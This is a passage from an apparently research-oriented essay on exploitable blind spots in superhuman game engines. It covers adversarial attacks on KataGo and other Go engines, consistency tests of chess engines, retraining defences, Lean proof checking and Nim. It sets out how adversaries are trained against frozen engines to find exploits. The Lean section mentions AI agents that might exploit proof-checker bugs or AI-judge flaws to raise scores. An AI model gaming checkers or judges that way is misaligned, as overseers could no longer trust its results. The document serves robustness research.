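To test whether the exploit was specific to KataGo, the team ran the encirclement adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent).

These win rates are low, but a player of the adversary's ordinary strength should win essentially no games. A gap in Go ratings corresponds to an expected win rate. A member of the team calculated in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-ranked player would be among the best 250 players in the world. The adversary, however, loses to weak amateurs. It also won these games by capturing rings, so they were not lucky wins of some other kind. With only five wins, the true rate against ELF OpenGo could be anywhere from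 about 1 to 8 per cent, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

The low rates are also weak evidence of how well a dedicated attack would do. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. David Wu thought the lack of training against these specific opponents probably explained most of the drop.

Pelrine got much better results using the encirclement exploit without a computer's help, beating both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. According to *Human games*, one of his wins was against a newly released KataGo network that the adversary had never trained on. A person could learn the exploit and adapt it to different opponents, so it cannot be a memorised sequence of moves or a pattern that only a computer could reproduce.

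Wu also entered test positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another engine that follows AlphaZero's method. All three badly misjudged rings, as KataGo had. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed similar errors by two strong Chinese engines, FineArt and Golaxy. A misjudged test position is weaker evidence than a lost game, because an opponent still has to bring the position about. But other players have since beaten FineArt with the exploit, so its errors did indicate a real weakness.

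This family of engines has weaknesses besides rings. They have had trouble with ladders, long chases across the board that are often the first tactic a beginner learns, so KataGo's developers added a hand-written module that detects them. After KataGo had trained on ring positions, the team found a different attack that leads it to give away two stones for no clear reason. *Positional adversarial training* reports that the attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

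So the weakness does extend beyond one engine, although the engines known to share it are closely related. The team was itself unsure whether to blame their convolutional networks or their training through self-play. (Later work tried an engine with a transformer network, the type used in language models.)

Exploits did not always transfer even between versions of KataGo. By the end of its training, the passing adversary won nearly every game against the latest network but only about 22 per cent against an older, weaker one. Partway through its training, the encirclement adversary was beating the latest network without search but doing worse against a very early version. Pelrine attributed this to the early version's many needless defensive moves, which often saved its stones by accident. If a weaker version of the same engine can escape an attack this way, it is risky to assume that an exploit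 will carry over to a different kind of system.

### Unlimited access to a copy of the opponent

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that almost anyone might lose under these conditions. For example, someone who could play millions of games against a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen might well find a way to beat him, and it would be unclear whether that person or their computer deserved the credit. The essay's author replied that chess players have always prepared with outside help and still have to apply what they learn at the board. The author also expected that only another very strong grandmaster could exploit any flaws the simulator revealed in Carlsen's play.

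Nobody can run this experiment, so the author's second point is a guess. The objection weakens the Go result less than it seems to. If strong human players had similar exploitable weaknesses, strong play would still be no guarantee against them, and the problem would be more common than the Go result alone suggests. But the objection is a reason not to treat KataGo's defeat as proof that engines lack some understanding that people have.

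Carlsen would presumably become suspicious after losing a few games to the same manoeuvre, whereas a frozen engine like KataGo can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Anyone can also download KataGo and practise against it, which isn't possible with Carlsen because no simulator of him exists. Unlimited access is a realistic assumption for publicly released systems. An attacker without it would have to practise on a similar system and hope that the exploit transferred. Pelrine managed this against a customised KataGo bot run by someone outside the team.

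### DeepMind's attack on AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues attacked Go agents that they had trained by AlphaZero's method. They used much the same technique, freezing the agent and training a program to beat it, with the agent's own network predicting its moves. They first attacked two agents that differed in how they had learned to evaluate positions. At 800 visits a move, the attacking program won about 20 per cent of games against the first agent and 40 per cent against the second. The second agent was the stronger player, winning about 77 per cent of the games between the two, so a developer who chose between them by match results would have picked the more exploitable one.

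The attack improved greatly when the researchers added a curriculum that began with an agent using a single visit and worked up to 800. They reported a win rate of around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90 per cent against the agent without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits, which still shows a serious weakness in the agent.

DeepMind's result is valuable confirmation from a separate team with a separately trained engine. But it is less clear that the agent was superhuman, because it had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues compared it with three opponents of known strength and estimated its strength at between roughly the world's top 300 and slightly better than the best human. The result therefore supports the view that AlphaZero's method leaves exploitable gaps, but the evidence that a clearly superhuman engine can have them comes mainly from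 KataGo.

### From one engine to other systems

The KataGo experiment proves that a system can be superhuman on average and still have exploits that are easy to use, though not necessarily easy to find. Wang and colleagues had chosen KataGo as an especially difficult target, so they also took their success to suggest that a broad range of other systems would be vulnerable.

This assumes that a strong engine is hard to exploit, which may be wrong if robustness depends more on varied training than on playing strength. The team attacked only Go engines of the same general type, so the experiment can't settle this. It also gives no estimate of how common exploits are among programs that learned in other ways, let alone among systems that don't play games.

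Failed attacks would help to answer that question, but they are hard to interpret. An attack may fail only because the attacker used a poor method or stopped too soon. Timbers and colleagues would have greatly underestimated their agents' weakness if they had stopped before trying a curriculum. Counting failed attacks as evidence of safety would therefore make exploits look rarer than they are, but counting only published successes would make them look too common.

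## Consistency tests in chess, and why errors there can be proved

Training an adversary takes a lot of computing power, and a lost game doesn't show exactly which of the engine's judgements were wrong. A consistency check tests the judgements directly by looking for answers that can't all be right, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer or play better than the engine.

### How two answers can prove an error

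Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give such tests a general form:

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) holds

The *x*s are inputs, the *y*s are their true answers, and P and Q are conditions that a person can verify. For example, P might be that one chess position is a rotation of the other, in a case where rotating the board doesn't affect play. Q is then that the two positions have the same value. The tester gives both positions to the engine and checks whether its evaluations, f(x₁) and f(x₂), satisfy Q.

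If all the engine's answers were true, they would satisfy Q, because the true answers do. A violation therefore proves that at least one answer is wrong. It doesn't show which, and both may be. It does set a minimum size for the error, however. If two positions share a true value *y* and the engine's evaluations of them differ by *d*, then

d ≤ |f(x₁) − y| + |f(x₂) − y|

so at least one evaluation is off by *d*/2 or more.

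Passing a consistency test is much less informative than failing one. A program that evaluated every position as a draw would satisfy every symmetry rule in chess. A Go engine that misjudged rings equally badly in every orientation would pass a rotation test and still lose to anyone who knew the ring attack.

### Tests on Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. They let it search 400 nodes for each position (a node here is much the same as a visit in KataGo), which they consider enough for superhuman play. They also removed nearly all randomness from the engine, so chance can't explain the results. They used four rules:

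- Forced move: when a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result.
- Recommended move: playing the engine's own preferred move should leave its evaluation about the same, because an evaluation should already assume best play by both sides.
- Mirrored position: if White and Black trade places, including whose turn it is, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
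- Board transformation: if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

The team used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games to test the first three rules. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 for the fourth rule, giving each side the same four pieces on random squares. They then applied seven transformations to each position and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluations.

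Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, so a difference of 1 equals the gap between a draw and a win. The table gives the share of positions where the difference exceeded each threshold.

| Rule | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 | Over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
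| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Small differences between evaluations don't matter much. With perfect play every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so an evaluation of 0.3 is a forecast, and two reasonable forecasts can differ slightly. A difference of more than 0.5 is harder to justify. About 180 of the generated positions and 120 of the recommended moves produced differences that large. These are tiny fractions, but no human can beat the engine in ordinary play, and a novice can see that its answers conflict.

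The rates for different rules aren't directly comparable, because the board transformation test had several chances to find a difference in each position and used positions unlike those in real games. Leela probably did so well on mirrored positions because engines of this family encode the board from the side of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image give the network almost identical inputs.

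More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. An eightfold increase in search, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut violations of the recommended-move rule by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. Plotted on logarithmic scales, violations fell in nearly a straight line as search increased. If that trend continued, cutting them a hundredfold would take between about 160 and 6,000 times as much search.

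The team also compared random sampling with a guided search for violations. They started with 1,000 generated positions and kept those whose evaluation changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. They then swapped pieces between these positions, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. The search required only the engine's evaluations, not its weights. With Leela at 1,600 nodes and 50,000 positions for each method, random sampling found about 25 evaluation differences above 0.5, while three guided runs found about 100, 250 and 150. Random sampling found about five differences above 0.75, and the guided runs found between 40 and 100.

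A random sample can fairly estimate how often an engine contradicts itself and still miss most of the worst cases that a modest search would find. But the guided search could put any piece on any square. An opponent would have to reach such a position through legal play, which nobody in this experiment tried to do.

### A rook move that loses to its own engine's evaluation

One of the violations comes from a master-level game. With Black to move, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended moving a rook to e8. For the position after that move, it estimated Black's chance at 0 per cent.

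If the rook move was Black's best, the two positions have the same value, and at least one of the estimates is wrong by 34 percentage points or more. If it wasn't, Leela recommended the wrong move. Either way, Leela made a mistake, and we can tell without any skill at chess.

Finding the mistake takes more information. Fluri and colleagues report that the recommended rook move is a blunder that gives White a chance to force checkmate, so the recommendation was wrong. The original estimate of 68 per cent might still have been reasonable if Black had a better move. The sudden drop in KataGo's estimated chance of winning the ring games would count as a similar violation, though it often came too late for KataGo to save the ring.

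### Stockfish, and whether an inconsistency is a fault

Fluri and colleagues also found violations of all four rules in Stockfish, which uses a different search method from Leela's. They tested one version that evaluates positions with a neural network and another that uses features designed by human experts, and gave each enough search to play as well as Leela in matches. The network version had differences above 0.5 in 0.8 to 1.8 per cent of positions, depending on the rule, and the hand-designed version in 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. These figures are higher than Leela's at least partly because Stockfish reports a win as certain when it rates it only as very likely, which inflates the differences.

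The comparison between the two versions of Stockfish is more useful. They were equally strong, yet one contradicted itself several times as often as the other, hand-designed version. The hand-designed version needed about 50 times as many search nodes to reach that strength, and when the team gave both versions the same number of nodes, it was no longer more consistent. Its consistency therefore seems to have come from the extra search, not the human-designed features.

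Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, dispute how much such violations matter. Metamorphic testing is software engineers' name for this kind of check. An earlier team had reported many violations in Stockfish when it looked ten half-moves ahead, often on random positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced those results, then tested 21,000 positions from online games at a depth of 20. Violations were much rarer, and for one symmetry almost none exceeded a third of a pawn (engines measure advantage in pawns). In a separate sample of 200 realistic positions, the violations stopped beyond some depth for every position.

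They traced most of the shallow violations to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. To save time, Stockfish skips any line that can't improve on the best it has found so far, so the lines it skips depend on which moves it considers first. Turning the board round changes that order. When the researchers modified Stockfish to use matching orders, 95 per cent of the differences at depth 10 disappeared for random positions and 64 per cent for real ones. They call the effect a feature and not a bug, because removing it would slow the engine down without improving its play.

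Some large differences remained at depth 20. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. On the mirrored board, it put Black ahead by 2.17 pawns instead of the same 0.66. The two evaluations were close again at depth 21. In about 0.4 per cent of the positions from online games, Stockfish found a forced checkmate on one board but missed it on the mirror image. The order of moves accounted for only some of these cases.

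Martin and colleagues are right that an inconsistency need not be worth repairing, but a wrong evaluation is still wrong once it has been explained. Their result is more useful for showing what kind of error this is. A blind spot is systematic, whereas an error that appears at depth 20 and vanishes at depth 21 is closer to noise, and an opponent would struggle to use it. Their explanation may not apply to Leela, which searches differently and whose network has to learn most of the board's symmetries from examples. Even so, Leela's violations prove that it makes gross errors but only hint at possible blind spots. The Go attacks remain much better evidence of exploits that take little effort.

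Weak players can be inconsistent too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave similar tests to six language models. Even the most accurate model differed from Stockfish by 3.3 pawns on average. When the board was rotated by a half-turn, each model's evaluations of the original and rotated positions were within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6 per cent of pairs, and the models often called the rotated position illegal. A high rate of violations may therefore just mean that a system is bad at chess.

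### Why this works on a board and seldom elsewhere

Several features of board games make it possible to prove a superhuman player wrong. The rules define exactly which moves are legal and what counts as a win, and every game ends in a result. Symmetries provide pairs of positions that must have the same value. For chess positions with up to seven pieces, people have computed tables of the correct results, so testers can check an engine's answers against them. Leela's generated positions had eight pieces, too many for these tables. Anyone can also easily return to a disputed position, try another move and let a strong engine play out both continuations.

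Errors in medical advice are harder to prove than errors in chess, because a doctor can't return a patient to an earlier condition and try the other drug. A randomised trial can show that one way of giving advice leads to worse results on average, but rarely that a particular recommendation was wrong, since patients sometimes recover despite bad treatment and die despite good treatment. Medicine also has no equivalent of a chess endgame tablebase to check recommendations against. Some consistency tests still apply. For example, a recommendation shouldn't depend on whether the notes give a weight in pounds or kilograms, and if it does, at least one of the two recommendations is unjustified.

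Well-worded questions about the distant future have definite answers, but the answers arrive too late to be much use. A single result also can't show that a probability was wrong, because events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. To judge a forecaster, we need many forecasts, and for questions about 2056 we'd need to wait 30 years. We can still check whether forecasts obey the laws of probability, and those of the language models Fluri and colleagues tested often didn't.

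Even the results of policy advice are open to dispute, since two people can agree on everything that followed a tax reform and still disagree about whether it succeeded. A country can't repeat a decade to compare policies, and a forecast may make itself true or false by changing what people do, a problem that Fluri and colleagues say their method doesn't handle. A tester can still catch contradictions and factual mistakes. But an adviser that consistently underrated one kind of risk wouldn't contradict itself, and its errors would be hard to tell from bad luck.

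### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics is a second domain where people can verify superhuman work. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This checking requires no mathematical insight, so the kernel can check a proof that nobody could have found unaided.

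In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with no paper explaining it. The code is 17 million lines long.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after checking that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, the code compiled, the code proved that exact statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed that the proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

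Computers did nearly all of this work, but people had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately, the statement is short, and experts had already vetted it. The project behind *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had added it to Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

A proof checker can't judge whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for example, an interval that includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum. One plausible Lean version leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false. Another amounts to the claim that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. A checker would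 rightly accept a proof of the trivial version, and a careless reader might take it for a proof of the theorem.

The informal original can be faulty too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from university textbooks to test translation into Lean, and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost necessary context when extracted.

Even a faithful statement may cover a narrower question than people assume. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a Lean-checked proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The proof assumes that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. That is one of the official forms of the prize problem, so the proof counts as a solution, but it doesn't settle what happens without such a force.

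The checker can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner, who created one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The Lean community responded by encouraging more independent checkers, 36 of which are now in a public collection, and by building checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. A model could likewise raise its score by exploiting flaws in an AI judge, but nobody can write down an exact specification of a good essay and prove that the judge follows it.

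A valid proof shows that one answer is right, but not how well the system that wrote it performs on other problems. To find a blind spot in an AI mathematician, researchers would need a class of theorems that people find easy and the system repeatedly fails to prove. Such a search is feasible because a short human proof shows that a theorem was within reach, and a checker can reject the system's bad attempts. It would be one of the better tests of the prevalence claim outside games.

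### What to infer from the lack of examples elsewhere

The best-known blind spots in superhuman systems come from board games, where people can most easily prove that such a system is wrong. So the lack of equally clear examples in other fields is weak evidence that systems there don't have blind spots.

Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a serious blind spot, and testers look for one and find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 9 per cent if their tests had a 90 per cent chance of revealing an existing blind spot, but only to about 49 per cent if they had a 5 per cent chance. A thorough attack on a Go engine may be close to the first case, while a review of policy advice by human experts is probably closer to the second.

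But the probability in the second case didn't rise above 50 per cent. Because blind spots are hard to detect, we shouldn't be reassured when nobody finds any, but that difficulty isn't evidence that they exist. Someone who started with an estimate of 5 per cent could keep it at about 5 per cent. To argue that medical or policy systems share the engines' problem, we need separate evidence, such as a common cause.

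A lack of correction in training could cause blind spots. A game engine learns the true result of every game and still kept a serious blind spot, so a system that seldom learns whether it was right might keep more of them. This is plausible, but it is an argument about feedback and needs its own evidence. A lack of feedback would also make the system less likely to become superhuman.

The selection also affects which systems we call superhuman. Where nobody can show that an answer is wrong, it is hard to show that a system's answers are better than an expert's. The systems we can confidently call superhuman therefore come mostly from fields with clear results, so even a complete survey of their blind spots would cover a biased sample of the systems people most want to know about.

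## Retraining experiments on whether narrow self-play data is to blame

KataGo misjudges large rings of stones, and the games it trained on contained almost none. If that shortage caused the errors, adding rings to the training data should fix them. KataGo's developers and outside researchers have both tried this, and the retraining works well against known attacks but poorly against new ones.

### How a counting rule fails on a ring

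David Wu's explanation is that KataGo's network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone, one step per layer, and that this method fails when the stones form a ring. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu gives the example of a stone in a row that runs from east to west. A total of three liberties arrives from the stone's eastern neighbour, the network adds the stone's one liberty to the north, and a total of four passes to the western neighbour. A separate total travels the other way. In a row, or in a group that branches like a tree, every total starts at a tip, so adding the totals from each direction counts each liberty once.

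A ring has no tips, so a running total passed along it can count the same liberties more than once. Suppose, to simplify, that 20 stones form a ring with four liberties spaced evenly around it. After 30 layers, the total passed in each direction has gone around one and a half times and reached six. The two totals add up to 12, three times the true number of liberties. When two groups are racing to capture each other, a group with 12 liberties can often ignore a threat that would soon kill a group with four.

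Wu compares the double counting to a familiar programming mistake, in which code explores connected places without recording where it has been, so it works on trees and fails on loops. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, and in top professional play a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few neural network layers can cover the whole shape.

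Wu tested part of this account by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring without letting the group inside escape, KataGo no longer misjudged the position. This is good evidence that the loop causes the problem, but it doesn't show how the network counts. The essay expressed doubt that miscounting could fully explain the problem, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving surrounded groups. Wu replied that KataGo should be able to solve those if only loops cause trouble. His confidence of over 70 per cent applies only to the general idea that a convolutional network and scarce data are together responsible.

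Counting liberties may not be the only rule that fails on groups that form loops. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, Wu discusses eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false by this rule can still keep the group alive. Beginners get this wrong too, but they usually understand it soon after it's explained. If several rules of thumb fail on loops, correcting one won't be enough.

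### Adding ring positions to self-play

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 per cent of self-play games from hand-written ring positions. As online players found other versions of the attack, the developers added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent. About two months after the change, Wu reported that the network's evaluations of many of these positions had changed dramatically and were still improving. He took the rapid change as further evidence that rings had previously been too rare for the network to learn from. The original adversary eventually stopped beating KataGo.

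Tseng and colleagues then attacked two of the retrained networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, by training existing adversaries further against them. The table also includes an earlier result by Wang and colleagues against a network from May 2023. The last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train its target.

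| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits a move | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

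KataGo is superhuman at all of these settings. The ring attacks win less often than the original attack did against the unprotected network, so the extra training helped. Tseng and colleagues found that the adversary aimed at the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect that the training had blocked many versions of the attack and left only a narrow range that worked reliably.

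In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks on the December 2023 network to training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 per cent to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary's from 91 per cent to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for the equivalent of 293 more days on one V100 chip. It won 75 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network. The extra training took only about 0.7 per cent of the compute used to train that network, so an attacker who already has an adversary needs comparatively little compute to adapt it to a repaired engine.

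The gift attack exploits a rule in most versions of Go that forbids moves recreating an earlier board position. It doesn't involve rings. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't capture one in return, because doing so would break this rule. A group of the adversary's that had looked dead then survives. KataGo had trained under the rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the ring training probably didn't create the weakness.

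### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks someone has thought of, so Tseng and colleagues tried an automatic method. They started with the network that Wang and colleagues had beaten, trained it against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. Games against the latest adversary made up 18 per cent of the network's training games, a far larger share than in KataGo's official training, and the rest were self-play.

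In each round, the engine soon learned to beat the current adversary in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. It seldom reached 100 per cent, even though the adversary was a very weak player by ordinary standards. The researchers then tested the final engine against the adversary from the ninth round of attack, which it had not trained against, and against two others they had trained separately.

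| Adversary | Engine's visits a move | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Separate adversary that leaves many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Separate adversary that opens by passing | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| The same adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

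All three adversaries used rings. The one that leaves stones open to capture started from an early version that hadn't yet learned the ring attack, but it still developed one. The engine could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many exposed stones. Instead, it protected a connection that looked threatened and lost the whole ring on the next move.

The separate adversaries' low win rates at 4,096 visits suggest that the nine rounds gave the engine some protection when it searches a lot. The amount of protection is unclear, because an adversary's progress is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for the equivalent of a few hundred V100-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth-round adversary still won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits, so the engine remained quite vulnerable.

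Each version of the engine generally beat every earlier adversary, given at least 16 visits, so its losses did not come from the cycle suggested in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, in which the engine would lose its defence of one corner while it learned to defend another. One likely reason it didn't forget is that games from all the earlier rounds stayed in its training data, which Tseng and colleagues had not planned. However, the engine didn't apply what it had learned to the next variation of the attack. The variations differed in the size of the group inside the ring, and some added a local fight over a single stone, but a person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly beat them all.

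Over the nine rounds, training the engine took 282 V100-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This favours the defender once an attack is known, but a defender who wants to find attacks first has to train both the engine and the adversaries. If each attack took the average adversary compute of these rounds, finding a hundred would take about 57,000 V100-days, more than the 41,511 used to train KataGo's May 2024 network.

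The defence may also have weakened the engine's ordinary play. The unprotected network that the engine started from won 66 per cent of its games against the final version, with both at 4,096 visits. In theory a Go engine can become more robust without playing any worse, but a network of limited size may have to give up some strength to do so. The researchers had also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training, which could account for some of the drop in strength.

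### Too few rings, or too few kinds of ring

The retraining results fit Wu's view that the error survived because data were scarce, since the network judged rings badly when its training games contained almost none and much better when they contained more. But the results don't show that self-play in particular was at fault. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. In a test based on 24 of the original adversary's games, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time against the ordinary convolutional network and 24 per cent of the time against the one that also had transformer layers. Human games leave the same gap because people rarely build large rings either. The drop to 24 per cent makes the mixed design one of the more promising newer defences,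 but a newly trained adversary would be a much harder test than these old attack games.

Scarcity also doesn't fully explain the failures, because the engine in the nine-round experiment trained on a great many rings and still lost to new ones. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is unsolved because there are too many special cases. Rings can differ in size, how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, and the kinds of eye they contain. Ten such features with three possible values each would give 59,049 combinations. A person can learn the principle from a few examples, but the network seems to need examples covering much of this variation.

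A much more varied set of rings might still be enough. The nine adversaries all descended from one another, and each settled on a narrow style, so the engine saw many rings of only a few kinds. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect an engine. Their results suggest that small collections of similar attacks are not enough, but nobody has yet shown how large or varied a collection would have to be.

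According to KataGo's training site, the project released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began switching self-play to them in late August. The site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked in their published work dates from May 2024, so we can't tell from their results how the current networks would fare.

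### Nim, where the right answer is always known

Nobody can list every mistake a Go engine makes, because nobody knows the best move in every position. The children's game Nim, however, has a known solution. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained programs to play Nim by AlphaZero's method and compared their choices with the solution. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2026.

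The solution is to write the size of each heap in binary, one above the other, and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, the player can win by making every column even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, two and five 1s. The winning move is to remove the whole heap of nine, which leaves zero, two, two and four.

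Zhou and Riis trained programs on games with five, six and seven heaps. They measured how often each program's value network correctly classified positions as winning or losing. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network | Winning move from the starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | Found |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | Found |
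| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | Not found after 4 million search steps |

The programs nevertheless got better at beating earlier versions of themselves, although the seven-heap program eventually stopped improving. Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in every position. A champion can succeed with limited knowledge if it can steer the game towards positions it understands, but an opponent who steers the game elsewhere can exploit the gaps in its knowledge.

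One five-heap position shows why search may not help. The heaps held 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters, and the only winning move was to take seven from the last heap. The policy network gave 97.4 per cent of its probability to taking eight, which loses. The value network correctly judged that taking eight was bad, but the search had so little encouragement to try anything else that it examined the winning move only about nine times in more than 4 million steps. (Zhou and Riis give a similar example from chess, where Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining over a million positions.)

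Two control experiments suggest that self-play was not the main problem. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the neural network with a table that stored a separate entry for every position. With the same training on five heaps, the table picked the right move about twice as often as the network. Self-play therefore supplied enough information to learn much better play, but the network failed to use it. In the other experiment, they changed the rules so that each player could take only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the same kind of network learned it within ten rounds of training. The remaining possible explanation is parity (whether a number is odd or even), which is hard for neural networks to learn from examples.

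These programs weren't superhuman, since anyone who knows the binary rule could beat them. They also used small networks, and Zhou and Riis say that they were diagnosing a difficulty, not proving that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim. In Queen Mary University of London's announcement, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis concludes that impressive performance doesn't prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. The Nim results support this, as long as "impressive" means beating similar programs.

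In both Nim and Go, a person can state the correct rule in a few sentences, but a network trained on millions of moves learns something that only partly matches it. You can usually get a good idea of who is winning at Go with a corner of the board covered, whereas you cannot tell who is winning at Nim if even one heap is covered. Rough rules therefore fail only in rare Go positions, but in almost all Nim positions once there are enough heaps. More examples greatly improved KataGo's judgement of rings, which also suggests that rings are easier for a network to learn than parity.

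So the Nim example is a reason not to blame every blind spot on missing data. It doesn't show that KataGo's weakness has the same cause as the failure in Nim, and it provides little evidence about how often other systems will face this kind of problem.

### Training against a population of opponents

If an engine's only opponent shares its mistakes, a natural remedy is to train it against many different opponents. In population-based training, developers keep a collection of players and train each new one against a mixture of them. One version, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly computes the best mixture of the existing strategies, trains a new player to beat that mixture and adds the player to the collection. A player trained only to beat a particular engine would be rewarded for surrounding that engine's rings, even if normal play gave no reason to do so.

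Tseng and colleagues consider this approach promising but tested it only partly, in their nine-round experiment, where the engine faced a series of specialised opponents and kept its games against all of them. The results are discouraging for a small population in which each member descends from the last. A population with varied starting points, or one rewarded for finding new kinds of attack, might do better. But if all its members used similar networks and learned mainly from ordinary games, they might all rate rings as safe and never attack one.

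The main obstacle is the amount of compute needed to find attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes two relevant methods. MAESTRO trains an agent on varying pairs of opponents and environments, so that it meets opponents in circumstances where they are especially hard to handle. MADRID searches for a diverse set of situations in which a finished agent fails, without training an adversary. A search of this kind takes little compute and could supply a wider range of training positions than nine adversaries did. The retrained agent would still have to be tested with a new attack, since the earlier defences also scored well against the failures already found.

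### Whether broad pretraining removes the problem

Large language models learn from a much wider range of material than KataGo, which is a serious objection to the transfer claim that engines' blind spots indicate where or why other AI systems will fail. A subject missing from one source often appears in another, and text contains explanations as well as examples. KataGo's training data never included the explanation that a ring's liberties should be counted only once, but a language model's may include a Go manual and could certainly include the solution to Nim.

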